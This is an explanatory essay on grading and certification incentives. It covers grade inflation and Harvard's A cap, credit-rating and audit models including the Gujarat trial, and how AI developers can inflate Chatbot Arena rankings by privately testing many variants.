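According to data cited in *Grade Inflation and Education Quality* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2012), the average grade at American colleges has risen by 0.1 to 0.15 points a decade since the 1980s, on a scale where an A is 4 and a B is 3. By 2016, 42% of grades at four-year colleges were As and 77% were As or Bs (Mansharamani, 2016, *How an epidemic of grade inflation made A's average*). But *Is the Sky Falling?* (2013), which uses four nationally representative samples, finds that grades generally rose in high schools and fell at four-year colleges in the decades after 1972.

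Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, Claybaugh (2025), reports in *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* that As made up 24% of grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025.

Higher grades don't prove that standards fell, because students may have improved. Harvard students reported spending 6.30 hours on each course outside class in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015. But nearly all the faculty Claybaugh surveyed thought that grades no longer matched the quality of the work. Even if every A were deserved, grades would have become much less useful to anyone choosing among the students. In 2025, the cutoff for Harvard's highest honours was an average of 3.989. A student who took 32 courses could qualify with one A−, but not two.

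### When employers cannot tell a good class from generous grading

A class may get many As because its students are unusually good or because its school grades generously. *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2007) shows how a school exploits this ambiguity when it knows the reason and employers don't.

Suppose a school has 100 graduates a year. In half of all years 60 of them are good, and in the other half only 30 are. In a demanding job, a good graduate is worth 1 to an employer and a weak one costs him 0.5. Employers compete, so they pay graduates what they expect them to be worth. If the school graded honestly and employers believed it, its graduates would earn 60 in total in a strong year and 30 in an ordinary one, for an average of 45. But honesty doesn't last:

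1. In an ordinary year, the school can give 60 As anyway, so that the class looks like a strong one.
2. Employers expect this. They reckon that an A student from a class with 60 As is good with a probability of 75%, and they pay him 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. The class earns 37.5.
3. This is more than the 30 that honest grades would bring in an ordinary year, so the school inflates, which is a form of covert falsification.

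In strong years, its graduates now earn 37.5 instead of 60. The school loses 7.5 a year on average because some weak graduates end up in jobs they do badly. It would gain from a binding promise to grade honestly, but it has no way to make one. Chan and colleagues also find that grade inflation spreads, because exaggerated grades at one school make it easier for another to exaggerate.

### When employers know the standard

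Grades can be coarse even when everyone understands how a school awards them. *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets*, by Ostrovsky and Schwarz, models schools that never lie but choose how much their transcripts reveal. In the model, the most desirable jobs go to the graduates with the highest expected ability, and each school wants the best average placement for its students.

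Suppose graduates with an expected ability of 60, 70 and 80 get jobs worth 6, 9 and 10 to them. A school has one student at 60 and one at 80. If its transcripts distinguish them, their jobs are worth 16 in total. If both get the same transcript, employers treat each as a 70 and the total is 18, so the school gives them the same grade. If the job for a 70 were worth only 7, that total would be 14, and the school would do better to grade them differently.

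The available jobs also limit how much schools merge students. As more schools merge their students, more graduates look like 70s, and some of them have to take worse jobs. Ostrovsky and Schwarz find that schools together reveal the same "balanced" amount of information in essentially all equilibria. If they revealed more, some students and employers would sign contracts before all the information came out. Requiring schools to publish more detailed grades may therefore lead employers to hire before those grades are available.

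### When schools compete on teaching too

Both of these theories take students' ability as given. In Boleslavsky and Cotton's model, schools can raise it. Two schools each have one graduate, and an employer has one job to fill. The employer gains 1 by hiring a good graduate and nothing by hiring a weak one, while a school gains 1 if its graduate gets the job. The model has three stages:

1. Each school chooses its quality *q*, which is the probability that its graduate is good. This costs *q*²/ρ², so a school with a higher ρ can teach well more cheaply.
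2. The schools see each other's quality, and each commits to a grading policy.
3. The employer sees both qualities, both policies and both grades. She hires the graduate who is more likely to be good, and tosses a coin if they look equal.

When the schools are free to choose how they grade, neither grades with complete accuracy. Suppose a graduate is good with a probability of 1/2 at school A and 1/4 at school B. School A uses a range of grades, each of which it gives to both good and weak graduates. School B produces too few good graduates to match those grades unless it openly fails its graduate half the time, and only when he is weak. A graduate it passes is then good with a probability of 1/2. School B's graduate never gets the job if he fails and gets it half the time if he passes, so his overall chance is 25%. With fully accurate grades it would be 37.5%, because a weak graduate from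 B would tie with a weak one from A.

A school therefore loses more by falling behind on teaching when grades are vague. Suppose ρ is 1 for both schools. With accurate grades, an extra percentage point of quality raises a school's chance of winning the job by half a point, whatever its rival does. At quality *q*, the investment required for that extra point is equivalent to giving up 2*q* points of winning probability, so both schools stop at a quality of 1/4. With free grading, the extra point raises a school's chance of winning by 2 points if its rival is at 1/4, and by 1 point if its rival is at 1/2. Both schools therefore raise their quality to 1/2.

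| Grading | Quality of each school | Chance that the employer hires a good graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1/4 | 44% |
| Free, if quality did not change | 1/4 | 33% |
| Free, with the quality schools then choose | 1/2 | 67% |
| Accurate, if quality stayed at 1/2 | 1/2 | 75% |

The second row shows the usual complaint about grade inflation, which is correct if quality is fixed. But employers do better in the third row than in the first, which illustrates Boleslavsky and Cotton's surprising claim that lenient grading can benefit employers because it leads schools to teach better. Employers would do best in the last row, but they can't get that outcome because schools would cut their quality back to 1/4 once grades were accurate.

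In this general model, schools blur the grades of good graduates as well as weak ones. Boleslavsky and Cotton also study schools that have only two grades and can only inflate them. In that case, quality rises from 0.25 to 0.35 in the same example. They find that if the schools are similar enough, useless grades can be better for the employer than accurate ones, because she then hires from whichever school teaches better and the schools compete fiercely on teaching.

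### What the surprising claim needs

Free grading is better for the employer than accurate grading only if the schools are not too unequal. If ρ is 1 for one school and 0.1 for the other, the weaker school has to spend 100 times as much for the same quality. The better school then has little competition, and free grading gives the employer a good graduate only 16% of the time, compared with 25% under accurate grading. The condition is fairly mild, since with ρ at 1 for the better school, free grading remains better until the weaker school's costs are about 18 times as high.

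The claim also counts only the employer's gain. In the equal case, each school wins the job half the time under either system, but lenient grading raises its spending on quality from 1/16 to 1/4 of the job's value. Together the schools lose 0.375, while the employer gains 0.23. Lenient grading therefore produces a net gain only if education has benefits that the model leaves out, such as what graduates themselves gain from being more able.

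Employers must be able to see how well each school teaches and how it grades, because better teaching can't make a school's grades more credible if nobody outside the school notices it. Employers must also lack a better source of information, because a good enough external exam affects schools the same way accurate grades do. According to Harvard College's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026), only 42% of American employers now screen applicants by average grade, down from 73% before the pandemic, and many use skills checks instead. Deans of law and medical schools told the college that inflated grades force them to rely on admissions tests more than they would like.

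The most doubtful condition concerns students. Boleslavsky and Cotton argue in VoxEU that lenient grading can also give students reasons to work harder, but the evidence from classrooms mostly points the other way:

- Koedel, in *As grades inflate, standardized tests keep us grounded*, cites a 2010 study by Philip Babcock in which students who expected higher grades made less effort.
- *Making the Grade* uses records of algebra classes from 2006 to 2016 and finds that pupils learn more from teachers with high grading standards, both in that course and in later maths courses.
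- Denning, Nesbit, Pope and Warnick, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Grade inflation sentences to ponder* (2026), find that inflating average grades lowers pupils' later test scores, college enrolment and earnings. Inflation at the pass mark has some good effects, since fewer pupils repeat a year and more finish high school.

These studies show that students lose something when high grades come easily, and better teaching would first have to make up for that loss. None of the studies compares rival schools, so they don't rule out the investment effect. Employers should not expect to benefit from lenient grading unless they can see that schools are actually investing more.

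### Why professors inflate even if the school would rather not

All three theories treat a school as a single grader, but professors award the grades, and they compete with one another for students. About half of the faculty surveyed for Claybaugh's report said they could not give the grades students had earned. Many feared losing enrolments or getting low student ratings, which can affect hiring and tenure. The fear of low ratings influences grading even though Harvard's own analysis found that grades predicted the ratings only slightly.

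A professor who grades generously gets the full benefit, but the whole university shares the damage to the value of a Harvard A. Devaluation was weaker for the same reason when each candidate decided for himself whether to cheat.

Appeals to restraint can still have some effect. Fox News reports that the share of As at Harvard fell by nearly 7 percentage points after Claybaugh's report, before any cap existed. But the response was uneven. *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026) reports that the share of students getting As in philosophy courses rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 62% nine years later and 66% the year after. Harvard College argues that appeals won't work for long because the professors who comply first lose students to those who don't.

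### What happened when colleges set limits

Starting in 2004, Wellesley College capped the average grade at a B+ in courses with more than ten students. Before that, the gap between the most and least generous departments could exceed 0.6 grade points (Econlib, 2014). Most departments in the humanities and social sciences had to lower their grades to comply, while economics and the sciences already met the limit. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) uses the departments that already complied as a comparison group. In the departments that had to change, grades became less compressed at the top, enrolments and the number of majors fell, and students gave their professors lower ratings.

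These results support the professors' fears about strict grading. The fall in enrolment isn't necessarily a loss, though, since high grades may have drawn some students away from subjects they would otherwise have preferred. More worryingly, racial gaps in grades widened in the affected departments. Harvard College expects that its own cap won't disproportionately affect students from poorly resourced high schools, because their average grades aren't significantly lower now. But compressed grades could hide such a difference.

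The Wellesley rule also let professors trade grades between students. In a course already at the limit, a professor who wanted to raise one student from a B+ to an A had to lower another from a B+ to a B−.

Princeton took a looser approach in 2004. It set a target of 35% for grades of A− and above and monitored departments' averages over several years. This let departments give more As in some courses than in others, but Harvard College notes that it also left no one clearly responsible for meeting the target. Princeton dropped the policy in 2014. Wellesley's policy was still in force after ten years, according to Wellesley Magazine's *Anti-grade-inflation policies come of age*, but its faculty later voted to lift it too. Harvard College knows of no evidence that the limits hurt graduates of either college in employment or admissions, though this is reassuring only if someone looked carefully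 for such evidence.

In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to cap As in each course at 20% of students plus four, starting in fall 2027 (Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*). They also voted 498 to 157 to use class ranks instead of average grades for internal honours and prizes. In a survey by the student association, 85% of respondents had opposed the cap, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. The university will review the policy after three years. By November 2026, Yale was also considering a cap (The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026)).

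### Comparing the remedies

We can compare the main remedies using the school with strong and ordinary years. The last column shows what its graduates earn in an average year. They would earn 45 if the school graded honestly and employers believed the grades.

| Remedy | What the school does in an ordinary year | Graduates' total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gives 60 As | 37.5 |
| Cap of 30 As | Gives 30 As | 30 |
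| Class ranks instead of grades | Ranks students honestly | 37.5 |
| Median grade on the transcript | Gives 60 As | 37.5 |
| External exam that shows how good the class is | Gives 30 As | 45 |

#### Caps

The cap ends inflation but does more harm than good here, because in strong years it denies an A to 30 good students. This case is extreme because the number of good students doubles from one year to the next. A well-chosen cap would make few such mistakes in a large course whose students are much the same every year, but more in courses that only the best students take. The Harvard Crimson's editorial *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) gives Harvard's most advanced first-year mathematics course as an example and objects that a common standard does not require a common distribution of grades.

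Harvard's extra four As per course are meant to reduce this problem, but they let small courses give a larger share of As. A lecture course with 100 students can award 24 As, while ten seminars with ten students each can award 60 in total. Harvard College expects As to make up about 34% of grades overall. Harvard sets no limit on A−, so a professor can give one to every student who misses an A, and grades would then bunch at A− instead of A.

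Professors can avoid Harvard's grade cap by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Some arts courses are considering this, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026). Harvard College rejected a more generous exemption that would have let courses give uncapped letter grades that didn't count toward a student's average. Under that exemption, students could have put all their effort into one or two capped courses and filled the rest of their transcripts with easy As.

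#### Class ranks

A school can't move one student up a ranking without moving another down, so it can't inflate ranks. Under Harvard's formula, a student with rank *r* from the bottom in a class of *n* gets a percentile rank of (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1), and students with the same grade share the average of their ranks. If everyone gets an A, everyone is at the 50th percentile, so the best students want their professors to distinguish between them. In a class of 100 where everyone gets an A or an A−, an A− puts a student at about the 40th percentile if 20 students get an A, and at about the 15th if 70 do.

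Ranks don't measure how good the class is, which is why the table shows no gain from them. They also give students a reason to choose weaker classmates and to avoid helping the ones they have. Harvard will use them only internally, so they won't change what employers see or remove the school's reason to inflate the grades on its transcripts.

#### Median grades

Publishing the median grade of each course lets an employer discount an A from a generous professor, if she knows that students in different courses are about equally good. It doesn't help her compare schools, because a median of A can mean either an excellent class or an easy standard. Boleslavsky and Cotton describe a model by Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman in which telling employers about grading policies helps students in strict courses, hurts those in lenient ones, and can leave students worse off overall.

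Cornell and Dartmouth hoped that publishing the median grade for each course would encourage students to take harder courses, but Claybaugh reports that only the most dedicated students did so. Harvard College feared that students would use the medians to find easy courses. Employers would also have learned little from the medians, since 73% of enrolments were in courses where the median grade was already an A.

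#### External exams

In the example, an external exam restores honest grading without replacing the school's grades. The exam only needs to show whether 30 or 60 of the graduates are good, so the school could give it to a random sample of them. Once employers know that a class has 30 good students, giving 60 As would bring its graduates only 15 in total, so the school does best by giving 30 As.

This remedy addresses the problem in Chan and colleagues' theory, where employers don't know how good the class is. It would not stop a school from merging grades in Ostrovsky and Schwarz's model, where employers already know the school's mix of abilities. Only an exam that every student takes, with individual results that employers can see, would prevent that. Such an exam would also remove the extra incentive that Boleslavsky and Cotton describe for schools to invest in teaching.

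External exams bring back the falsification problems described in earlier sections, since schools can teach to the test or alter the answers. If teachers give the exam to their own pupils, as some did in Chicago, the school keeps some of the control the exam was supposed to take away.

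## Deciding who certifies, who pays and whether results may be withheld

An external exam takes grading away from the school, but somebody still has to choose and pay the examiner. In many markets the tested party does both. Companies pay credit rating agencies to judge how likely they are to default on their bonds, and factories hire the auditors who measure their pollution. Such a tester, or certifier, depends on fees for its income, so it may prefer a test that attracts customers to one that informs the receiver. The tested party may also be free to withhold a bad result.

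### Why a monopoly certifier reveals so little

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studies a certifier that can discover the quality of a good, which the seller already knows, and then chooses what to tell buyers. The certifier announces a fee and a disclosure rule, and can credibly commit to that rule, as Quesada and Peyrache spell out in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*. Lizzeri finds that in a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier does best to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

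Suppose goods vary in their value to buyers, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and are worth nothing to their sellers. Buyers pay what they expect a good to be worth, and they assume that a good without a certificate is worthless. The certifier can give every seller the same certificate. Certified goods then sell for 50 and uncertified ones for 0, so the certifier can charge each seller almost 50. Buyers learn nothing from the certificate, and sellers pay for it only because buyers would otherwise assume their goods are worthless.

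The certifier would earn much less if it published each seller's exact quality. Its best fee would be 25, which only sellers with quality above 50 would pay. The rest would sell uncertified for 25, the average quality of their group. The certifier would earn 25 from half the sellers, or 12.5 per seller in the market.

If a fifth of the goods were worth less than nothing to buyers, such as unsafe toys, the certifier would fail them. Passing them would reduce the fees it could collect from other sellers by more than it would gain from the sellers of the bad goods. The minimal standard then matches the receiver's baseline standard. That would be enough for a regulator who only approves or rejects, but a buyer who cares how good a product is couldn't tell an excellent toy from a barely safe one.

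A seller has no reason to raise quality from 40 to 90 if his certificate stays the same. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let sellers choose their quality. The certifier in their model improves buyers' information and encourages better goods, although quality stays below what sellers would provide if buyers knew everything.

### How a rival can force disclosure

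Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a seller at 90 keeps almost nothing after paying the monopoly. If a rival publishes exact quality for a fee of 10, the seller can keep 80. As the best sellers move to the rival, the average quality of those with the old certificate falls. Buyers then pay less for goods with that certificate, so the next-best sellers want to move too. Competition pushes down the fee for exact certificates until nearly every seller buys one.

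This cure assumes that each certifier keeps to the rule it announced and that a seller cannot withdraw his result after seeing it. If either assumption fails, competition can make certificates worse.

### Choosing among several ratings

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) drops the second assumption. In its model, companies that issue assets can look at several ratings and publish only the best. The published ratings are too high, even though every agency's rating is right on average.

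Suppose an asset is worth 50, and each agency independently rates it 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. One agency's ratings average 50. If the issuer asks two agencies and publishes the better rating, buyers see a 60 three times out of four and a 40 otherwise, for an average of 55.

An issuer gains more by shopping for ratings when agencies disagree more. If a complex asset is rated 40, its issuer might have an even chance of getting a 60 from the next agency, so if buyers take ratings at face value, he can expect to gain 10 points by requesting a second rating. For a simple asset, where agencies err by only half a point, he can expect to gain half a point. If a rating costs the equivalent of one point, he shops only when the asset is complex. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that ratings became inflated only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, although issuers had been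 paying for them since the 1970s, because assets had become more complex.

Shopping also harms receivers who aren't fooled by it. Suppose several agencies each offer a free version of the test from the opening section, and their mistakes are independent. Each version passes 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. Of 100 candidates, 30 are good, and the receiver gains 1 by approving a good one and loses 1 by approving a bad one. If she knew who was good, she would gain 30.

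| Number of agencies | Receiver's gain if she sees every result | Receiver's gain if candidates show only their best result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 23.6 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 27.2 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 29.1 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 29.4 | 0 |

The agencies are equally accurate in both columns. Adding agencies helps the receiver if she sees every result, but harms her if the candidate chooses which one she sees. With six agencies, nearly half the bad candidates pass at least one test, so she does best to reject everyone. She could protect herself by demanding a result from every agency, but only if she knew which agencies existed and each of them tested every candidate.

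### When honesty depends on future business

The other assumption, that a certifier keeps to its rule, is also doubtful. In a passage quoted in Skreta and Veldkamp's slides, Tom McGuire, a former head of Moody's, described banks that paid the agency only if it gave the rating they wanted. An agency paid this way has a reason to inflate its ratings, and the main restraint is the risk to its reputation.

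Suppose an agency earns 1 for the rating the issuer wants and nothing for an honest bad one. A false rating has a 5% chance of being discovered, in which case the agency loses all its future business. If that business is worth 30, the expected loss is 1.5 and the agency stays honest. If a new competitor takes half the business, the expected loss falls to 0.75 and the agency inflates the rating, even though nobody has shopped around.

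Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, consider agencies' temptation to inflate ratings together with issuers' ability to shop for them. They find that a market with two agencies is less efficient than a market with one, even if all the agencies follow the same rating policy, because issuers can shop. Agencies inflate more when reputation matters less to them or when more investors take ratings at face value. The paper recommends that issuers pay before the agency proposes a rating and that the law require publication of every rating an agency produces. Paying first means that the agency's fee for that bond does not depend on a favourable rating, and mandatory publication prevents shopping. An agency might still be lenient in the hope of rating the same company's next bond.

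### What happened when Fitch grew

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this variation in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* They compared the two older agencies' ratings across industries and years from 1995 to 2006, allowing for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year.

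The older agencies gave more generous ratings where Fitch's share rose. Where it rose by 14 percentage points, about one company in five received a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. With detailed controls for each company's finances, the estimate fell to one in nine. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

The ratings also became less informative. Their relation to bond yields was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch had a large share than in those where it had a small one. Companies rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade when Fitch's share was 13%, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was 31%. The change may be smaller than these two figures suggest, since the default tests used fewer than 200 defaults. When Becker and Milbourn used the full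 rating scale, the default risk of a typical speculative company fell from 2.4 to 1.5 times that of a typical investment-grade one.

Default was no harder to predict from company accounts in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which suggests that ratings didn't look worse there because the companies were harder to judge. Fitch's share also didn't follow the demand for credit. Becker and Milbourn acknowledge that they can't conclusively rule out some other cause.

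Shopping is an unlikely explanation here, because the two older agencies rate practically every American corporate bond and publish the rating even if the issuer refuses to pay. Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' incentive to protect their reputations. Their study left out complex assets such as mortgage-backed securities, so it provides little evidence about them. Shopping is much easier with those assets, because issuers can avoid a rating by withholding the data an agency would need.

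Competition doesn't always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite one study in which insurance ratings became more informative when a second agency entered the market, and another that found benefits from competition among equity analysts. Analysts have two advantages over rating agencies. They are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts, and those forecasts soon prove right or wrong, whereas a bond rating may not be tested for ten or twenty years.

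### Tests whose results the seller can hide

A seller who takes only one test can still hide the result, but this doesn't help him if buyers know he has one. Suppose the values of goods are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If buyers paid 50 for a good with no reported result, every seller whose good was worth more than 50 would report his. The remaining goods would then be worth 25 on average, so sellers with goods worth more than 25 would report too, and so on until only those with the worst goods stayed silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

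The disclosure of progressively worse results stops early if some sellers have nothing to report. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, give the example of a doctoral student who sends a paper to a journal before looking for a job. She mentions an encouraging reply and keeps quiet about a rejection. Employers can't tell whether a silent candidate has had a rejection, is still waiting for a reply or never submitted a paper.

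In a model by DeMarzo and colleagues, a seller doesn't know the quality of his good at first. He chooses a test, which may produce no result, and then decides whether to disclose any result he gets. Buyers learn which test he took only if he discloses the result. DeMarzo and colleagues prove that he chooses the test that minimizes buyers' estimate of the good's value when he discloses nothing. They call this the minimum principle.

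To see why, suppose goods are again worth between 0 and 100 and a quarter of tests produce no result. Buyers expect a pass-or-fail test with a pass mark of 50. Sellers then pass 37.5% of the time and get 75. The rest stay silent and get 35, the average value of their goods, so sellers get 50 on average overall. If one seller secretly takes a test with a pass mark of 33 instead, he passes half the time and gets about 67 when he does. When he fails or has no result, buyers still pay him 35, because they think he took the harder test. His average rises to almost 51.

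Such a switch is unprofitable only when the mark is 33, and a seller who shows no certificate then also gets 33. This mark is too low to be very informative. A seller whose good is worth 34 passes and gets 67, although the average uncertified good is worth about as much as his. Prices would follow quality most closely with a mark of about 58, so a regulator could improve the market by setting a minimum standard for certificates. If only one test in a hundred produced no result, sellers would choose a mark of about 9, and passing would be almost as uninformative as Lizzeri's certificate.

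Every result here is genuine, and the designer raises the pass mark because sellers would choose one that is too low. When agents falsify results, she raises it to keep undeserving agents from reaching it.

Silence would still be worth 33 if the test measured quality exactly, so a seller has no reason to pay extra for an exact test. This fits how product labels work. Harbaugh and Rasmusen point out in *Coarse Grades* that the voluntary American Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its exact energy use.

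Two changes to the model lead to harder tests. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a monopoly certifier sets a higher standard than sellers would choose, but its fee discourages some of them from taking the test. If sellers already know something about their goods, those with favorable information choose harder tests to set themselves apart.

### The audit trial in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. No audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when an honest one would have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the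 measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform on 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure pollution again after a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
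- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also commissioned repeat measurements at some plants under the old system, without using them to reward or punish anyone. Auditors there reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat measurements exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

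The false readings clustered just below the limit. For particles, 73% of audit readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' repeat readings. Honest effort to meet the limit can also produce a cluster, but then the repeat readings would have clustered there too, and they did not.

Under the reform, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at their plants in the reformed group, so better firms joining the trial can't be the only reason for the improvement.

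The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit, compared with over 70% where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

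Because the trial introduced the changes as a package, the researchers can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, but the timing wasn't randomised. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors would eventually bribe the people who recheck them. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

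The reform gave auditors a reason to tell the truth, but they still might not see a plant's normal emissions, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters just for that day. To detect this, the regulator also needs the unannounced visits.

### Four questions about a certifier

The parts of the Gujarat reform support one another. An auditor who gets more money but no checks can pocket it and keep inventing readings. Checks are weak if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. And an auditor assigned at random will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. A designer who relies on an outside certifier should therefore ask all of the following questions.

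1. Who selects the tester? If the tested party does, leniency wins customers. The receiver can choose instead, or assign testers at random. Where a tester needs time to get to know a client, as a financial auditor does, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of several years.
2. Who pays, and for what? The fee should cover the cost of a proper test and shouldn't depend on a favourable result. Making the receiver pay has its own difficulty, because information is easy to pass on. Becker and Milbourn note that rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers in the early 1970s, when photocopying became cheap. Skreta and Veldkamp warn that a return to ratings ordered by investors would reduce bias but could destroy the market for ratings. A compulsory levy paid into a common fund would avoid both problems.
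3. Who can suppress a result? If tested parties can, the designer should at least register every test before it starts and record whether it produced a result. The receiver then knows when someone is hiding one and can treat silence as failure. This question also matters for AI leaderboards that let developers keep scores private, and for AI developers' agreements with outside evaluators.
4. Who rechecks the tester? The rechecker should have no hope of working for the tested party. In Gujarat, the colleges were not eligible to audit these plants themselves. The penalty has to make up for the lies that nobody rechecks. If the designer rechecks one report in five, a tester caught lying must lose at least five times what the lie earned him.

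## Running a public AI leaderboard or benchmark

A public leaderboard ranks AI models by their results on a shared test. The test may be a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) or an ongoing vote by users. Customers and investors rely on the rankings, so a developer wants a high rank however good its model is.

A developer has two main ways to get a high score without building a better model. Selective submission means testing many versions and publishing only the best result, as issuers of complex bonds could do with ratings. Contamination means that test questions or answers get into the training data, so the model can recall solutions instead of working them out.

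### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in May 2023 as a university project and became the best-known leaderboard for chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena then reveals the names. Only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Arena calculates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the gap between two models' ratings determines how often one beats the other. On the usual scale, the chance that A beats B is

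1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another is expected to beat it 64% of the time. Arena chooses the ratings that make the votes it received most likely. A win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models can be compared without meeting. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A ends up 200 points above C and is expected to beat it 76% of the time.

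The leading models have similar ratings. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model beat the 20th-place model only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 56 points, or about three points per place. Chance alone can move a rating by more than three points. For a model that faces equally strong opponents with well-established ratings, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

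### Twenty-seven private variants

Arena also lets developers test unreleased models under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this practice. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 battles using a script that asked each model who it was. They found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the image leaderboard. The method relies on models naming their own maker, and the researchers could not identify a further 14.

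The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta had 27 variants shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models and made one model public, which ranked second. People could not download that model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised for human preference. Arena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

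### How much luck adds to the best result

Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants and publishes the highest rating. Each rating includes some chance error, so the highest is usually one that chance has raised. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of 10 ratings is on average 1.5 standard errors too high, and the best of 27 is 2.0 too high. The table converts these errors into points.

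| Equally good variants tested | Average inflation in standard errors | In points, with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each | With 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

The median model had 3,464 votes when it joined the leaderboard, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026). With that many votes, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would gain about 12 points, or roughly four places.

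Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names, without telling Arena. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the two ratings did not really disagree. The margins imply a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models with errors of that size will differ by 12 points on average. But a developer who can choose which rating to publish will choose the higher one, which in this case would rank the model above four others that the lower rating would put it below.

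In a second trial, Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is more than twice its standard error, so at least some of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

### Separating luck from a better choice

The two sides gave very different estimates of how much private testing raises a model's score. In their main text, Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but in a summary they reported about 100 points from testing 10. Arena found a gain of about 11 points in its own simulation, after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

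Arena's figure is close to the 14 points in the table. The larger figures require the variants' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 or 65 points. Voting errors of 6 points cannot produce that much spread, so most of it must come from differences in quality that the simulation assumed. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes this objection and argues that picking a better variant is not a problem, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

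Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the voting error has a standard deviation of 6. The observed ratings then have a standard deviation of 10, because the variances add (64 + 36 = 100), and the best variant will look 20 points better than the average one. Real differences account for 64% of the variance, so about 13 of the 20 points are real and 7 are luck. If the variants were equally good, the developer would gain 12 points, all of them luck. Testing variants that really differ therefore produces a larger total gain, with fewer points due to luck.

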